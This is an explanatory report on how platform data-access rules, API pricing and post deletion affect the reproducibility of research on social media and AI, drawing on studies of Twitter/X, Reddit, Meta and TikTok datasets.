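# Platform data access and the reproducibility of research on AI and online behavior

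## What does this research need from companies, and what would it take to repeat it?

Research on online behavior covers what people do on social networks, search engines and similar services, and increasingly the AI systems on them. Private companies hold most of the evidence. A sociologist tracing how a rumor spread and a computer scientist counting automated accounts both need posts stored on a company's servers. The company decides who may have the posts, at what price and under which terms of service (the contract for using its site, including what a researcher may collect, keep or publish). If it changes those terms after a study is published, other people may be unable to check the result.

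What researchers need from companies depends on what they study. To study how people behave on platforms (what they post, share, follow and search for), researchers need posts, profiles and dates, and ideally a record of what each person saw. Others study automation on platforms, including recommenders (the programs that choose and rank what each user sees), bots (accounts that software operates) and posts that language models write. To study a recommender properly, a researcher would want to know which version was running and for whom. Companies constantly show different versions of a feature to different users, which is called A/B testing. Researchers have asked for records of these tests, according to a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) wrote up in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Still other researchers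 study AI models that companies offer as services, such as ChatGPT. They send in questions and read the answers, so they mainly need the model to stay available and stay the same. These categories overlap in practice. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, point to ChatGPT inside the search engine Bing and the chatbot Grok inside the social network X.

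A bot detector is a program that estimates from an account's profile and posts whether a person or software runs it. It learns from examples already labeled "bot" or "human", so a team training one needs many accounts and trustworthy labels for a good share of them. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, assembled what was, to their knowledge, the largest public collection of this kind, from Twitter (now X) between July and September 2020. They started with well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sports, followed links outward for up to three steps, and ended with 229,573 accounts. For each account, they requested the 200 most recent posts and all 38 available profile fields from Twitter, which gave them 33,488,192 posts in total.

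### How a program asks for data

Feng and colleagues used an API (application programming interface), which lets a program request data or model outputs from a company's servers. X's *Quickstart* covers the simplest case. The researcher opens a developer account, registers an app and copies its access token, which works like a password. The researcher's program then sends X the token and a post's ID number, which appears at the end of the post's web address. X's server returns a short block of structured text with the ID, the wording of the post and its edit history. To get anything else, such as the date or the number of likes, the program must request it by name. A single request can cover 100 posts.

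A program can request profiles the same way. The example in X's *Make Your First Request* fetches an account's creation date, self-description and follower count, all of which bot detectors use. APIs for AI models also work this way, except that the program sends a prompt and the model generates its answer at the time of the request.

Rate limits and prices both restrict how much data a program can fetch. A rate limit caps the number of requests a program can make in a set period. X's *Rate limits* gives the example of 900 requests per 15 minutes. The server rejects any further requests with an error code until the next window opens. A price tier is a package with a fixed fee and a fixed allowance. In November 2025, X offered a free tier with 100 reads a month, a Basic tier with 15,000 for $200, and larger packages above them. By mid-2026, X had switched to charging per item, at half a cent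 per post and one cent per profile.

For a dataset the size of TwiBot-20, the rate limit hardly matters. At 100 posts per request and 900 requests per window, a program could download all 33.5 million posts in about four days. But the Basic tier's allowance would have stretched the download over 186 years, and at 2026 prices the posts cost about $167,000 and the profiles about $2,300. Few university groups can spend that much to check someone else's paper. X still sells access, but many platforms have shut down their data programs altogether in recent years, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) records.

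### Why researchers share ID numbers

Platforms such as X mostly forbid researchers from giving their copy of the data to another team that wants to repeat the study, or allow it only in small amounts, so researchers began publishing lists of post IDs instead. Anyone with the list can download the posts again through the API, which is called rehydration. X's *Restricted use cases* recommends this method because the recipient gets the current version of each post.

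X's *Developer Policy* requires everyone who stores posts to delete any that disappear from X. The rule is reasonable, because an embarrassing post that someone deletes could otherwise survive in any number of research copies, but it also keeps X the sole supplier. X's published limits on what researchers may share are inconsistent. On one page, X lets academics share unlimited IDs for non-commercial research and lets anyone give a recipient up to 50,000 full posts or profiles a day, as long as they stay off the public web. On another, X sets that daily limit at 500 and lets academics share only as many IDs as it has approved in writing.

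Rebuilding a dataset from a list of account IDs requires downloading the accounts from the platform again, and some can't be retrieved. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a batch rehydration of Twitter accounts in which 70,842 failed to come back. The batch method doesn't show why an account is missing, so the researchers had to look up the missing accounts one at a time to learn that Twitter had suspended 9,639 of them. Accounts that do come back have also changed, since follower counts move and owners rewrite their descriptions. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) concludes that, in bot research, an old label no longer fully applies to the newly downloaded profile.

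### Reproduction and replication

Repeating a study can mean reproducing it, which is rerunning the same analysis on the same data to check the result, or replicating it, which is asking the same question with newly collected data. These definitions match those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), though Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) note in *From Guidelines to Practice* that different fields use the words inconsistently. For the bot detector, reproduction means training the same program on the 2020 files and comparing the score, while replication means collecting and labeling new accounts and running the study again.

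Reproduction alone can miss flaws in how a dataset was built. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined why Twitter bot detectors often score almost perfectly on existing datasets. They found that very simple decision rules did nearly as well on most of the datasets, and that what a detector learned from some datasets did not carry over well to others. They traced the high scores to how each team had collected and labeled its accounts. Reproduction would not have revealed this, because every faithful rerun would have produced the same high score.

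Researchers cannot reproduce an analysis once the posts it used are gone, but another team can still attempt a replication as long as the company lets it collect new posts. In rehydration, a team uses the original study's list of post IDs to download the posts again. If the results differ, the cause may be an error in the original study or posts missing from the new download.

Changes to a service make studies harder to replicate. An archived dataset will still yield the old result, but new data may reflect different conditions. Twitter's "verified" badge is an example. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained a detector on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, in which 46 percent of the humans and 1 percent of the bots had the badge. Twitter began selling the badge in late 2022. If a detector did worse on current accounts, that could mean the old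 score was inflated, or just that the badge is now weaker evidence of who owns an account. Momeni and colleagues see this ambiguity across social media research wherever teams fail to document how they collected and cleaned their data. Studies of AI models face it too, because companies keep updating and retiring the models.

Some data are open only to the original team, so outsiders cannot reproduce its work. X's developer agreement (2025) imposes this limit on anyone who obtains data under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online services, which gives researchers rights to data in Article 40. They may share the data only within the approved team and with the regulator and others named in the law. A second team must therefore get its own approval to replicate the work. Even the original team may not be able to keep the data permanently, since X tells developers to delete all X data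 within ten business days after their API access ends.

### What a second team would need

For the bot detector, the full list runs as follows.

| What the second team needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The list of accounts and post IDs | The original team, within X's sharing limits |
| Posts and profiles as they stood on the day of collection | The original team, if it kept a copy and may share it |
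| API access, for rehydration or fresh data | X, which sets prices and rate limits and may discontinue any feature |
| The "bot" and "human" labels | The original team and its annotators, and X wherever a badge or suspension served as a label |
| Labeling instructions and the annotators' individual votes | The original team |
| Code, settings, random seeds, and the split between training and test accounts | The original team |
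| The same versions of the software libraries | The libraries' maintainers |
| Rival detectors for comparison | Their makers, and X where they run on live data |
| Knowledge of what X removed or changed at the time | X |
| Permission to train on the posts and publish the findings | X |

The labels also depend partly on the company, even when researchers do the labeling. Feng and colleagues had five annotators, hired through the crowdwork firm Appen, judge each account, and accepted a label when four of the five agreed. For less clear cases, they sent the accounts questions by direct message and judged the replies, and they settled the rest among themselves. But they counted any account with Twitter's verification badge as human from the start. A second team could hire new annotators, but it could not get the same replies, and the badge rule would now count bots as human if their owners had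 paid for a badge. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) relied on the company even more, taking 2,389 of its 4,569 bot labels from Twitter's own suspensions and the rest from two outside tools, BotSentinel and Botometer.

Several rows of this table applied to the work of Katyal, an independent researcher. From account history alone, Katyal's detector ranked a random bot above a random human about 98 percent of the time. But the data were eight years old, because Katyal had no access to a current labeled collection. The maintainers of TwiBot-20 release the full labeled version only on application, and Katyal could not complete that process in time, so the test on outside data used a public sample of 100 accounts without labels. Katyal also could not compare the detector with Botometer, the reference tool in the field, because it scores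 live Twitter data and has no public version that runs on archived profiles.

Companies are not to blame for every result that nobody can repeat, and the maintainers in that story are academics. Momeni and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 6 percent of published social media studies made their data available, and a large analysis of machine learning and language research in which 14 percent of repeated scores matched the originals exactly and 59 percent were worse. Random seeds, software versions and poor documentation account for much of this. In the team's own 47 test sessions, volunteers who tried to rerun published methods succeeded most often when they had clear instructions and a ready-made computing environment.

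X's binding agreement bans the use of its posts to train "a foundation or frontier model", which a small bot detector is not. However, X's plain-language summary lists training any machine learning model except Grok as a prohibited activity. X's ordinary API terms also require written permission before anyone publishes research that tries to identify behavior that breaks its rules. Malicious bots break those rules, so a team that repeated TwiBot-20 today on the ordinary terms would need X's consent to publish its findings.

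### When the company studied also keeps the evidence

Independent replication matters in any science because people make mistakes. In this field, the company under study also decides what evidence outsiders get, and its own research teams see far more, as *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) notes. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that research APIs increasingly return the content that survived moderation rather than what users originally saw. The most blatant bots may therefore be gone before a researcher studying them can collect the data.

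Companies say they tightly control data access to protect privacy. The concern is real, since raw posts can identify people, especially when combined with other data. The companies' argument would be stronger if they applied it evenly, but *The Accountability Paradox* found that every platform it examined gave commercial partners more data than it gave researchers.

In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platforms favored alternatives to sharing data directly. One was "independence by permission", in which researchers state their hypotheses and the company runs the tests. Such dependence can also affect which questions researchers ask. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) observes that the platform's constraints and priorities may shape the study.

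Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with about two dozen prominent researchers on studies around the 2020 US presidential election. An independent group, which shared a member with the Pierri and colleagues team, later found that this research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, and the research did not disclose the change. Rerunning the original analysis on the same data would have produced the same flattering numbers. The project's official independent observer concluded that regulation allowing independent research is indispensable.

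## How and why did platforms close their data?

Twitter opened its first public API in 2006, when it was still a small company. Bastos, in *Accountable Social Platforms*, credits that openness with making Twitter the most studied social network. The later APIs that Bastos (2026) lists in *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets* include one that streamed posts as people published them and a compliance API that let researchers check whether posts they had stored were still online.

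In January 2021, Twitter added a free academic program that let researchers search its whole archive, according to a revised version of *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020). Dang, a Reuters reporter, wrote that they could download about 10 million posts a month. X's *Developer terms* limited the program to people at academic institutions doing non-commercial work, so journalists and campaign groups had to use the ordinary API.

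Researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* admitted that the field came to depend on Twitter partly out of convenience. Twitter never had as many users as Facebook, but its data was much easier to get.

Facebook had restricted its own APIs by then. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A Cambridge University researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz app, using an API that gave apps data on the people who installed them and on those people's friends. Facebook had closed off most of the friends' data by 2015. After the scandal it also restricted the APIs for pages, groups and events, which other academics were using to study public discussion. Many of them turned to CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had bought in 2016 that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and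 Instagram.

### The closures of 2023 and 2024

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In early February 2023, the company gave about a week's notice that free API access would end on February 9. More than 83 organizations and 450 individuals signed a letter of protest, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. Twitter launched paid tiers in March and said it was looking for new ways to serve academics, but cut off their access in the meantime, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023).

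The cheapest paid tier cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, a thousandth of what the academic program had provided for free. Michigan Public (2023) reported a $5,000 tier above it. Enterprise packages cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023).

Some teams lost access in the middle of a study. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) used a data field showing which app had published each post to tell ads from ordinary posts. While the researchers were collecting data, Twitter withdrew both the field and their free academic access. Even a team willing to pay for access could not repeat the audit the same way unless X restored the field.

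Reddit announced its own charges in April 2023. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access, Fortune (2023) reported. Reddit set the price at 24 cents per 1,000 API calls, and only for apps that made more than 100 requests a minute, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Few academic projects need to exceed that rate.

Researchers lost more when Reddit cut off Pushshift in May 2023. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* explains that Pushshift collected and stored Reddit posts for researchers and moderators. Reddit's own API returns only about the latest 1,000 posts in any list, so anyone who wanted a community's full history needed an archive like this. Reddit later let Pushshift operate again, but only for moderators.

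Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. In June, its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was still admitting research teams only gradually, according to *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024). This made it harder for researchers who had lost access to Twitter data to study Facebook or Instagram instead.

### What access costs in late 2026

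X moved to pay-per-use pricing in February 2026 and kept free access only for apps that serve the public (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). It added the new pricing to its developer terms in April (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). According to Blotato, a software vendor, X began moving subscribers off the old Basic plan in June and off the Pro plan in September. In November, a post still cost half a cent (Akdogan, *X API Pay Per Use*, 2026).

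| Plan | Monthly price | Posts per month | Price per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic program, 2021–2023 | Free | About 10 million | $0 |
| Basic, 2023 | $100 | 10,000 | $10 |
| Basic, 2025 | $200 | 15,000 | $13.33 |
| Pro, 2023–2026 | $5,000 | 1 million | $5 |
| Enterprise, lowest reported price in 2023 | $42,000 | 50 million | $0.84 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | No fixed fee | Up to 3 million | $5 |

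Small studies have therefore become cheaper since 2023. A student who needs 10,000 posts now pays $50 instead of $100. Large studies are still restricted, because X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. That many posts cost $15,000, and the cap is less than a third of the old free academic allowance. Anyone who needs more must negotiate an enterprise contract, for which X no longer publishes prices.

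*X/Twitter*, an assessment by the Brazilian university lab NetLab UFRJ, rates access to X's posts as "limited" in Brazil, the EU and the UK, mainly because of cost. The lab does credit X with a well-documented API that is open to anyone with a developer account.

Paying X doesn't guarantee access either. X says its pay-per-use plan is for hobbyists, prototypes and small apps, and its description doesn't mention academic research. X can also suspend customers at any time and require them to apply for an enterprise plan.

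Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires everyone, including researchers, to get explicit permission before collecting any data through the API. Reddit is also building a program for academics called Reddit for Research, with privacy technology from the nonprofit OpenMined (OpenMined, *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access*). Lofgren (2024), a member of the US House of Representatives, had pressed Reddit about researchers' access in an August 2024 letter, reminding the company that it had provided such access in the past.

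### The clauses that matter most to researchers

X's limits on sharing are strictest for people outside universities. Without written permission, they can send a recipient only 1.5 million post IDs every 30 days. At that rate, a charity would need almost two years to send someone all the post IDs from TwiBot-20, a bot-detection dataset with 33.5 million posts.

The duty to delete gives X power over data researchers have already collected, because X can end the contract immediately and for any reason, then demand proof of deletion. It can also audit a developer's records once a year, or more often with reasonable cause. In 2023, Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Reddit's rule is narrower and requires apps to delete their copies of posts that Reddit users have deleted.

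Scraping (collecting data automatically from web pages, without the API) is the obvious way around a paywall. Twitter used to allow some automated collection, but since 2023 X has banned it for any purpose without prior written consent. In 2024, X added a fixed penalty of $15,000 for anyone who breaks its terms while viewing more than a million posts in a day. That is three times the $5,000 list price of a million posts through the API. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, called the change disturbing and urged X to reverse it. The penalty was still in the terms that took effect on October 9, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that researchers who use both scraping and the API may also hesitate to publish findings from scraped data for fear of losing API access.

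X's ban on AI training, introduced in June 2025, covers both building a large model from scratch and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Researchers often make hate-speech detectors by fine-tuning a language model on labeled posts. The ban could well cover this, depending on which models count as "foundation" models.

Other rules limit what researchers may study or publish. X forbids developers from inferring an individual user's political beliefs, religion or health, although it allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. This makes it hard to study, for example, whether conservatives and liberals share different news, unless users agree to take part. X also treats aggregate figures such as the number of active accounts as confidential, but researchers need such figures to publish the share of accounts that are bots.

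X limits developers to the use they described when they applied, and they need new approval for any substantial change. This suits an app with one function better than a research project, because researchers often change their question after seeing the first results. X may also change its policy without notice, so a second team may not be allowed to use the original team's method.

### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

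Companies have given three main reasons for these restrictions: privacy, the cost of running servers and the commercial value of the data.

Privacy is a good explanation for Facebook restricting access to friends' data. The friends had never agreed to take the quiz, and an academic had passed their details to a political consultancy. Privacy is a less convincing explanation for the April 2018 restrictions, which also covered public pages.

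X likewise says its rules protect users, which is fair for the deletion rule. But privacy can't explain the paywall. Twitter closed a program for academics doing non-commercial work, and X now sells the same kind of data to companies as well as researchers, provided they describe a permitted use, verify a phone number and pay.

Reddit had a better privacy case against Pushshift, which kept copies of posts that users later deleted. Even so, Reddit let moderators keep using the archive under new conditions. It could have offered researchers similar access in 2023.

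Serving data also costs platforms money. Reddit said it spent "multi-millions of dollars" a year on giving outside apps its data. But Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, estimated that the new fees would cost Apollo alone about $20 million a year, as Fortune (2023) reported in June. Huffman disputed the estimate, and Reddit's figure is too vague for an exact comparison. Selig said that Reddit, in calls with him, also cited the "opportunity costs" of people not using its official app. Reddit shows ads in that app, so it had a motive to charge more than its costs.

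X charges developers a tenth of a cent to fetch one of their own posts and half a cent to fetch someone else's, though the server does much the same work in both cases. Unless X sells the cheaper service at a loss, server costs can account for no more than a fifth of what researchers pay.

The remaining explanation is the value of the data, above all for training AI. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and Reddit has nearly two decades of people answering each other's questions. When he announced the charges, Huffman wrote that Reddit could "no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use". Reddit later licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. According to Signal Census, an unsigned industry site, the Google deal was worth $60 million a year. A free public archive like Pushshift would have undercut those sales.

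X's behavior also fits this motive. X loosened its rules on AI training by third parties in October 2024, according to iAfrica. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and in June X banned others from training rival models on its content. Vidonne thinks X was probably protecting the competitive value of its posts (*X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, 2025). Roth suggests it may also have been preparing to sell licenses of its own (*X's new policy prevents companies from using posts to 'fine-tune or train'*).

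AI is a weaker explanation for Twitter's paywall of February 2023. Michigan Public attributed the paywall to a slump in online advertising, which had left Twitter and Reddit looking for new income. The data's value to any buyer gives the companies a reason to stop researchers from reselling posts or putting them on the open web, but it doesn't justify charging commercial rates to academics who agree to do neither.

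None of the three reasons fits CrowdTangle's closure well. CrowdTangle covered public posts, and Meta was not selling the data. Meta presented the Content Library as the better tool, but that doesn't explain why it closed CrowdTangle while teams were still waiting for access to the Content Library.

Many researchers suspect that companies also want less scrutiny. Some of those interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* worried that platforms can use application forms to reject projects likely to embarrass them. X's rule that researchers need its permission to publish findings about violations of its policies supports this suspicion, because the rule doesn't save server capacity or protect users' privacy. Still, this is evidence about what the rules allow, and no internal document from X, Reddit or Meta cited here shows that their purpose was to avoid criticism.

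### How much research was lost

For *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues searched eight databases for studies based on Twitter data. Their October 2025 revision, which corrects an error in how they extracted citations for the 2024 version, counts 33,306 studies published between 2006 and 2024, with 610,738 citations. The number of studies published each year had grown by a median of 25 percent annually, but it rose by only 0.6 percent in 2023 and fell by 13 percent in 2024.

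Together these changes put the 2024 total about 12 percent below that of 2022. If growth had continued at 25 percent, the 2024 total would have been nearly 80 percent higher than it was. But 25 percent is a high baseline, because the median includes the early years, when the field was tiny and grew fast, so some slowdown was likely anyway.

The count probably also understates the damage because research takes a long time to publish. Murtfeldt and colleagues point out that much of the work published in 2024 probably used data collected before the shutdown, and they expect further decline. A paper based on an archive from 2021 counts the same as one based on new posts, so the total can remain high for years after researchers lose the ability to observe what is happening on the platform.

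The search is also imprecise. When the team checked samples from each database by hand, between 80 and 97 percent of the papers were relevant. A count of published papers also leaves out projects that people abandoned or never started.

In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology companies, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. The researchers reported that more than 100 projects had been canceled, halted or moved to other platforms, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). About half were worried about legal action. Two months earlier, X had sued a nonprofit that documented hate speech on the platform.

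Megan Brown presented a survey of 168 research groups at a conference in June 2024, according to Bruns's write-up. About 60 percent of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. This looks like the same survey, because the sample sizes differ by only one, 60 percent of 168 is about 101, and both accounts describe researchers moving to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. Neither account mentions the other, so the match isn't certain, but it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmations.

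According to the Columbia Journalism Review interview, about half of the survey's respondents were concerned about being sued, but according to Bruns's notes, over half had canceled projects because of that concern, a much stronger finding. The weaker version is safer to rely on because the interview was with one of the survey's own researchers, whereas Bruns was summarizing a talk.

The 60 percent figure also does not describe Twitter research as a whole, because the Coalition surveyed researchers whom the new policies had affected, and those with a canceled project had more reason to answer than those who had already finished theirs. The survey shows that at least about 100 projects were disrupted, but not what share of the field they made up.

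Some of the disruption may benefit the field. Bruns welcomes the move to other platforms up to a point, since researchers had studied Twitter more than its number of users justified. But he notes that they still choose platforms based on where they can get data. Reddit was the most popular destination in the Coalition's survey, but it had already cut off Pushshift by the time researchers responded.

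## How much of a shared dataset disappears, and does the loss change results?

Even researchers who can pay for API access won't recover a whole dataset, because some of its posts will have disappeared from the platform. Researchers call this dataset decay. It matters most to people who rehydrate old data, since they need to know whether the remaining posts would still give the original result.

### Why posts vanish

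Users delete single posts, close their accounts, or protect their accounts, which hides their posts from everyone except approved followers. Platforms remove posts, block them in some countries, or suspend an account, which takes down everything it posted. On Twitter, retweets disappeared along with the original tweet, so when the company suspended Donald Trump, researchers also lost other people's retweets of him.

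Which posts disappear depends on why they were removed. If posts vanished at random, a rehydrated dataset would be a smaller copy of the original, with about the same percentages and averages. Deletions because of typos cause nearly random loss. But when a platform suspends accounts for hate speech, it removes the posts that a hate-speech researcher needs. Users' own deletions can also be selective. Research reviewed in *Message Deletion on Telegram* found that people often regret and delete posts about politics, religion or drinking, and that protesters delete messages in case the police search their phones.

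Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, cites an extreme case from Turkey, where bots had created at least 47 percent of local trending topics. For 70 percent of these fake trends, every post that had made the topic trend was gone. Because researchers could not see the bots, at least five studies had attributed the bots' campaigns to the public.

### How fast ordinary posts disappear

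*A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) examined 30 datasets of tweets about elections, disasters, sports and other events, recorded live between 2012 and 2016. In May 2016, Zubiaga tried to download all 147 million tweets again using their IDs, then compared the two versions of each dataset on four measures.

- Completeness is the share of items that came back. It was 81.4 percent for tweets and 80.0 percent for authors, but 86.8 percent for hashtags, because a hashtag survives as long as one tweet containing it does. Some older datasets had lost over 30 percent of their tweets.
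- Representativity is whether the surviving data have the same distribution as the full original. Zubiaga tested 22 features with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Wording, hashtags and language showed no significant difference. Follower counts, retweet counts and the set of authors did.
- Similarity compares the survivors with random samples of the same size from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The text scored at least 0.999, but the authors scored only 0.76 in the 2012 data.
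- Changingness is how often the details of surviving tweets had changed. For tweets from 2012, the author's follower count had changed in over 99 percent of cases and the author's self-description in 75 percent.

Zubiaga concluded that someone who recovers 70 percent of a dataset, for example, can treat it much like a random 70 percent sample. That is much more reassuring for research on wording than for bot detection, which often relies on profiles. The evidence on wording also has a weakness, because a t-test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two datasets are the same, and an average over all the words in millions of tweets can hide the loss of one small group.

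Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, measured the speed of decay more closely. They first collected every tweet from one second of each hour over a full day in March 2022, then looked for the same tweets again each day. After 24 hours 6.1 percent had gone, and after ten days 10.8 percent. For the longer term, they took IDs from archives of Twitter's random 1 percent stream covering five years, drew five samples of 100,000 for each point in time, and rehydrated them. They fitted this curve to the results:

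f(x) = A · exp(K · x) + C

Here f(x) is the share of tweets still available and x is their age in days. A is the share that gradually disappears, K sets how fast it disappears, and exp is the exponential function. C is the share that the curve never falls below. The best fit was A = 0.40, K = −0.0017 and C = 0.46.

The formula estimates that 84 percent of tweets are still available after a month, about 68 percent after a year, 58 percent after two years and 48 percent after five. Pfeffer and colleagues fitted it only to tweets at least a month old because it misses the rapid losses of the first days. At age zero, it gives 86 percent instead of 100.

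The team also tried a curve without a floor (C = 0), on which every tweet eventually disappears. The version with the floor explained another 8 percent of the variance. Five years of data can't show that 46 percent of tweets will last forever, but an older collection gives the floor some support. Of the team's 165,267 tweets from 2011 to 2014 about online firestorms (sudden waves of outrage), about 45 percent were still available in 2022. The team warns that the curve can't predict events such as a mass departure of users.

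Decay can distort a study even when it is random. Suppose people tweeted about a topic equally often for five years. A researcher who collected the tweets at the end would find 84 percent of the month-old ones but only 48 percent of the five-year-old ones, so interest in the topic would seem to have grown by 75 percent.

### Why sensitive topics lose more

Elmas used the Internet Archive's copy of Twitter's 1 percent stream, which keeps tweets that later became unavailable on Twitter. In a control group of 3.48 million random tweets from 2020, 61 percent were still available in October 2021. About 70 percent of tweets about the iPhone remained available, compared with only 15 percent of tweets about QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory.

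The remaining tweets also came from users who leaned further left on average. Elmas estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). The control group's average moved from 0.15 to −0.23, although the method could score users for only 15 percent of the tweets. In the QAnon data, the missing tweets mostly promoted the theory and many of the remaining ones criticized it, so a researcher who rehydrated that dataset to study believers would largely be reading tweets by their opponents.

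Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, examined the 16 political science papers in seven leading journals that had shared usable tweet IDs. Küpfer classed six of the datasets as sensitive because they covered disinformation, bots, hate speech, violence or terrorism, and in May 2023 tried to download up to 10,000 tweets from each of the 16. On average, 78 percent of the tweets were available in the nonsensitive datasets and 36 percent in the sensitive ones. The sensitive group is small, but age probably doesn't explain the gap, since the average publication year was 2020 for both groups. The 78 percent figure is consistent with *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025), which recovered 8,616 of 10,000 tweets by members of parliaments in April 2023.

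Küpfer then tried to reproduce a 2023 study by Kim of violent political tweets around the 2020 US election, but could retrieve only 35,552 (16.5 percent) of the 215,923 tweets whose IDs Kim had published. One of Kim's main findings was that violent tweets targeted women in politics more than men, after controlling for party, office and follower count. In the retrieved tweets, that effect fell to about zero, and the original pattern around the Capitol riot of January 2021 did not appear.

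Kim's finding may still be correct. When Küpfer resampled the surviving tweets to restore the original balance of party and gender, the gender effect returned, though with much more uncertainty. The check is partly circular, because the finding concerns how often violent tweets mention women, and the resampling restored the share of mentions that went to women. But it shows that selective loss could account for the failed reproduction.

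Despite their apparent conflicts, these studies largely agree on how quickly tweets disappear. For tweets spread evenly over 2020, Pfeffer and colleagues' formula predicts about 64 percent availability in October 2021, close to the 61 percent in Elmas's control group. Zubiaga's datasets lasted longer, perhaps because Twitter moderated less before 2016 and because many of the events, such as the Super Bowl, gave it little reason to suspend anyone.

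The studies also measured different things. Zubiaga tested the wording of whole datasets. Pfeffer and colleagues counted tweets without analyzing their content, but warned that someone using old Twitter data to study online abuse might instead be studying how well Twitter removes it. Elmas and Küpfer looked at who was missing and what those people had written.

The main disagreement is over Zubiaga's advice to treat surviving tweets as a random sample. Küpfer applied the same t-test to Kim's dataset of violent tweets and found that both the words and the hashtags had changed significantly, so the advice is unsafe for sensitive topics.

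Large differences between categories can survive heavy data loss. Elmas rehydrated a dataset of 2.6 million tweets about immigration and recovered 57 percent. Tweets that portrayed immigrants as a threat survived less often (46 percent) than those that portrayed them as heroes or victims (about 65 percent), but "threat" was still the most common of the three portrayals. Smaller differences may not survive such losses.

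The studies disagree most about why tweets disappeared. Pfeffer and colleagues sorted missing tweets by Twitter's error messages and counted 56 percent as deleted and 44 percent as protected. Elmas used Twitter's compliance API, which gave more specific reasons, and attributed 54 percent of losses to suspensions, 34 percent to deletion and only 10 percent to protected accounts. Pfeffer and colleagues had no category for suspensions, so they must have counted them as deleted or protected. Elmas's breakdown is therefore the better guide to who removed the tweets. In Elmas's data, the causes also varied by topic, and suspensions accounted for only 15 percent of losses among tweets about the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

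### What happens on TikTok, Reddit, YouTube and Telegram

For *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 TikTok posts about Germany's federal election of February 2025. When they checked again in June 2026, 39.7 percent of the posts were gone. Based on TikTok's status codes, they estimated that creators had withdrawn about two thirds of the missing posts and that TikTok had removed or restricted the rest. The posts counted as withdrawn by creators include posts from accounts that no longer exist, some of which TikTok may have banned.

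The right-wing party AfD appeared in 42.6 percent of all posts but 49.8 percent of the missing ones. By those figures, about 54 percent of the AfD posts survived, compared with 65 percent of the others. Someone who rehydrated the list would find the AfD in about 38 percent of the remaining posts and underestimate its presence in the campaign.

TikTok's enforcement affected 13 percent of the collected posts, whereas the company reports removing less than 1 percent of videos in any quarter. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers political posts over about 16 months and the second covers all videos over three months. The true share for political posts is probably higher than 13 percent. TikTok says it makes about 94 percent of its removals within the first day, and Ruiz and colleagues would have missed most of these because they collected posts four days after publication.

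Losses on TikTok can also be fast. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* recorded the posts that TikTok recommended to a test account during the same campaign. By early March 2025, 23 percent were no longer available. Political posts were less likely to remain online than other posts (54 percent compared with 79 percent). At least a third of the missing posts had passed 100,000 plays, so obscurity doesn't explain the losses. These figures come from a single account's feed and may not hold for TikTok as a whole.

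Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and remove many comments. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) started with 750,777 archived comments, kept the 432,495 under relevant posts, and found that 20 percent of those had lost their text. Moderators or Reddit had removed 72,148 comments, and users had deleted 14,789 of their own. Another 8,148 comments kept their text even though the users who wrote them had closed their accounts. On Twitter, closing those accounts would have made the posts unavailable.

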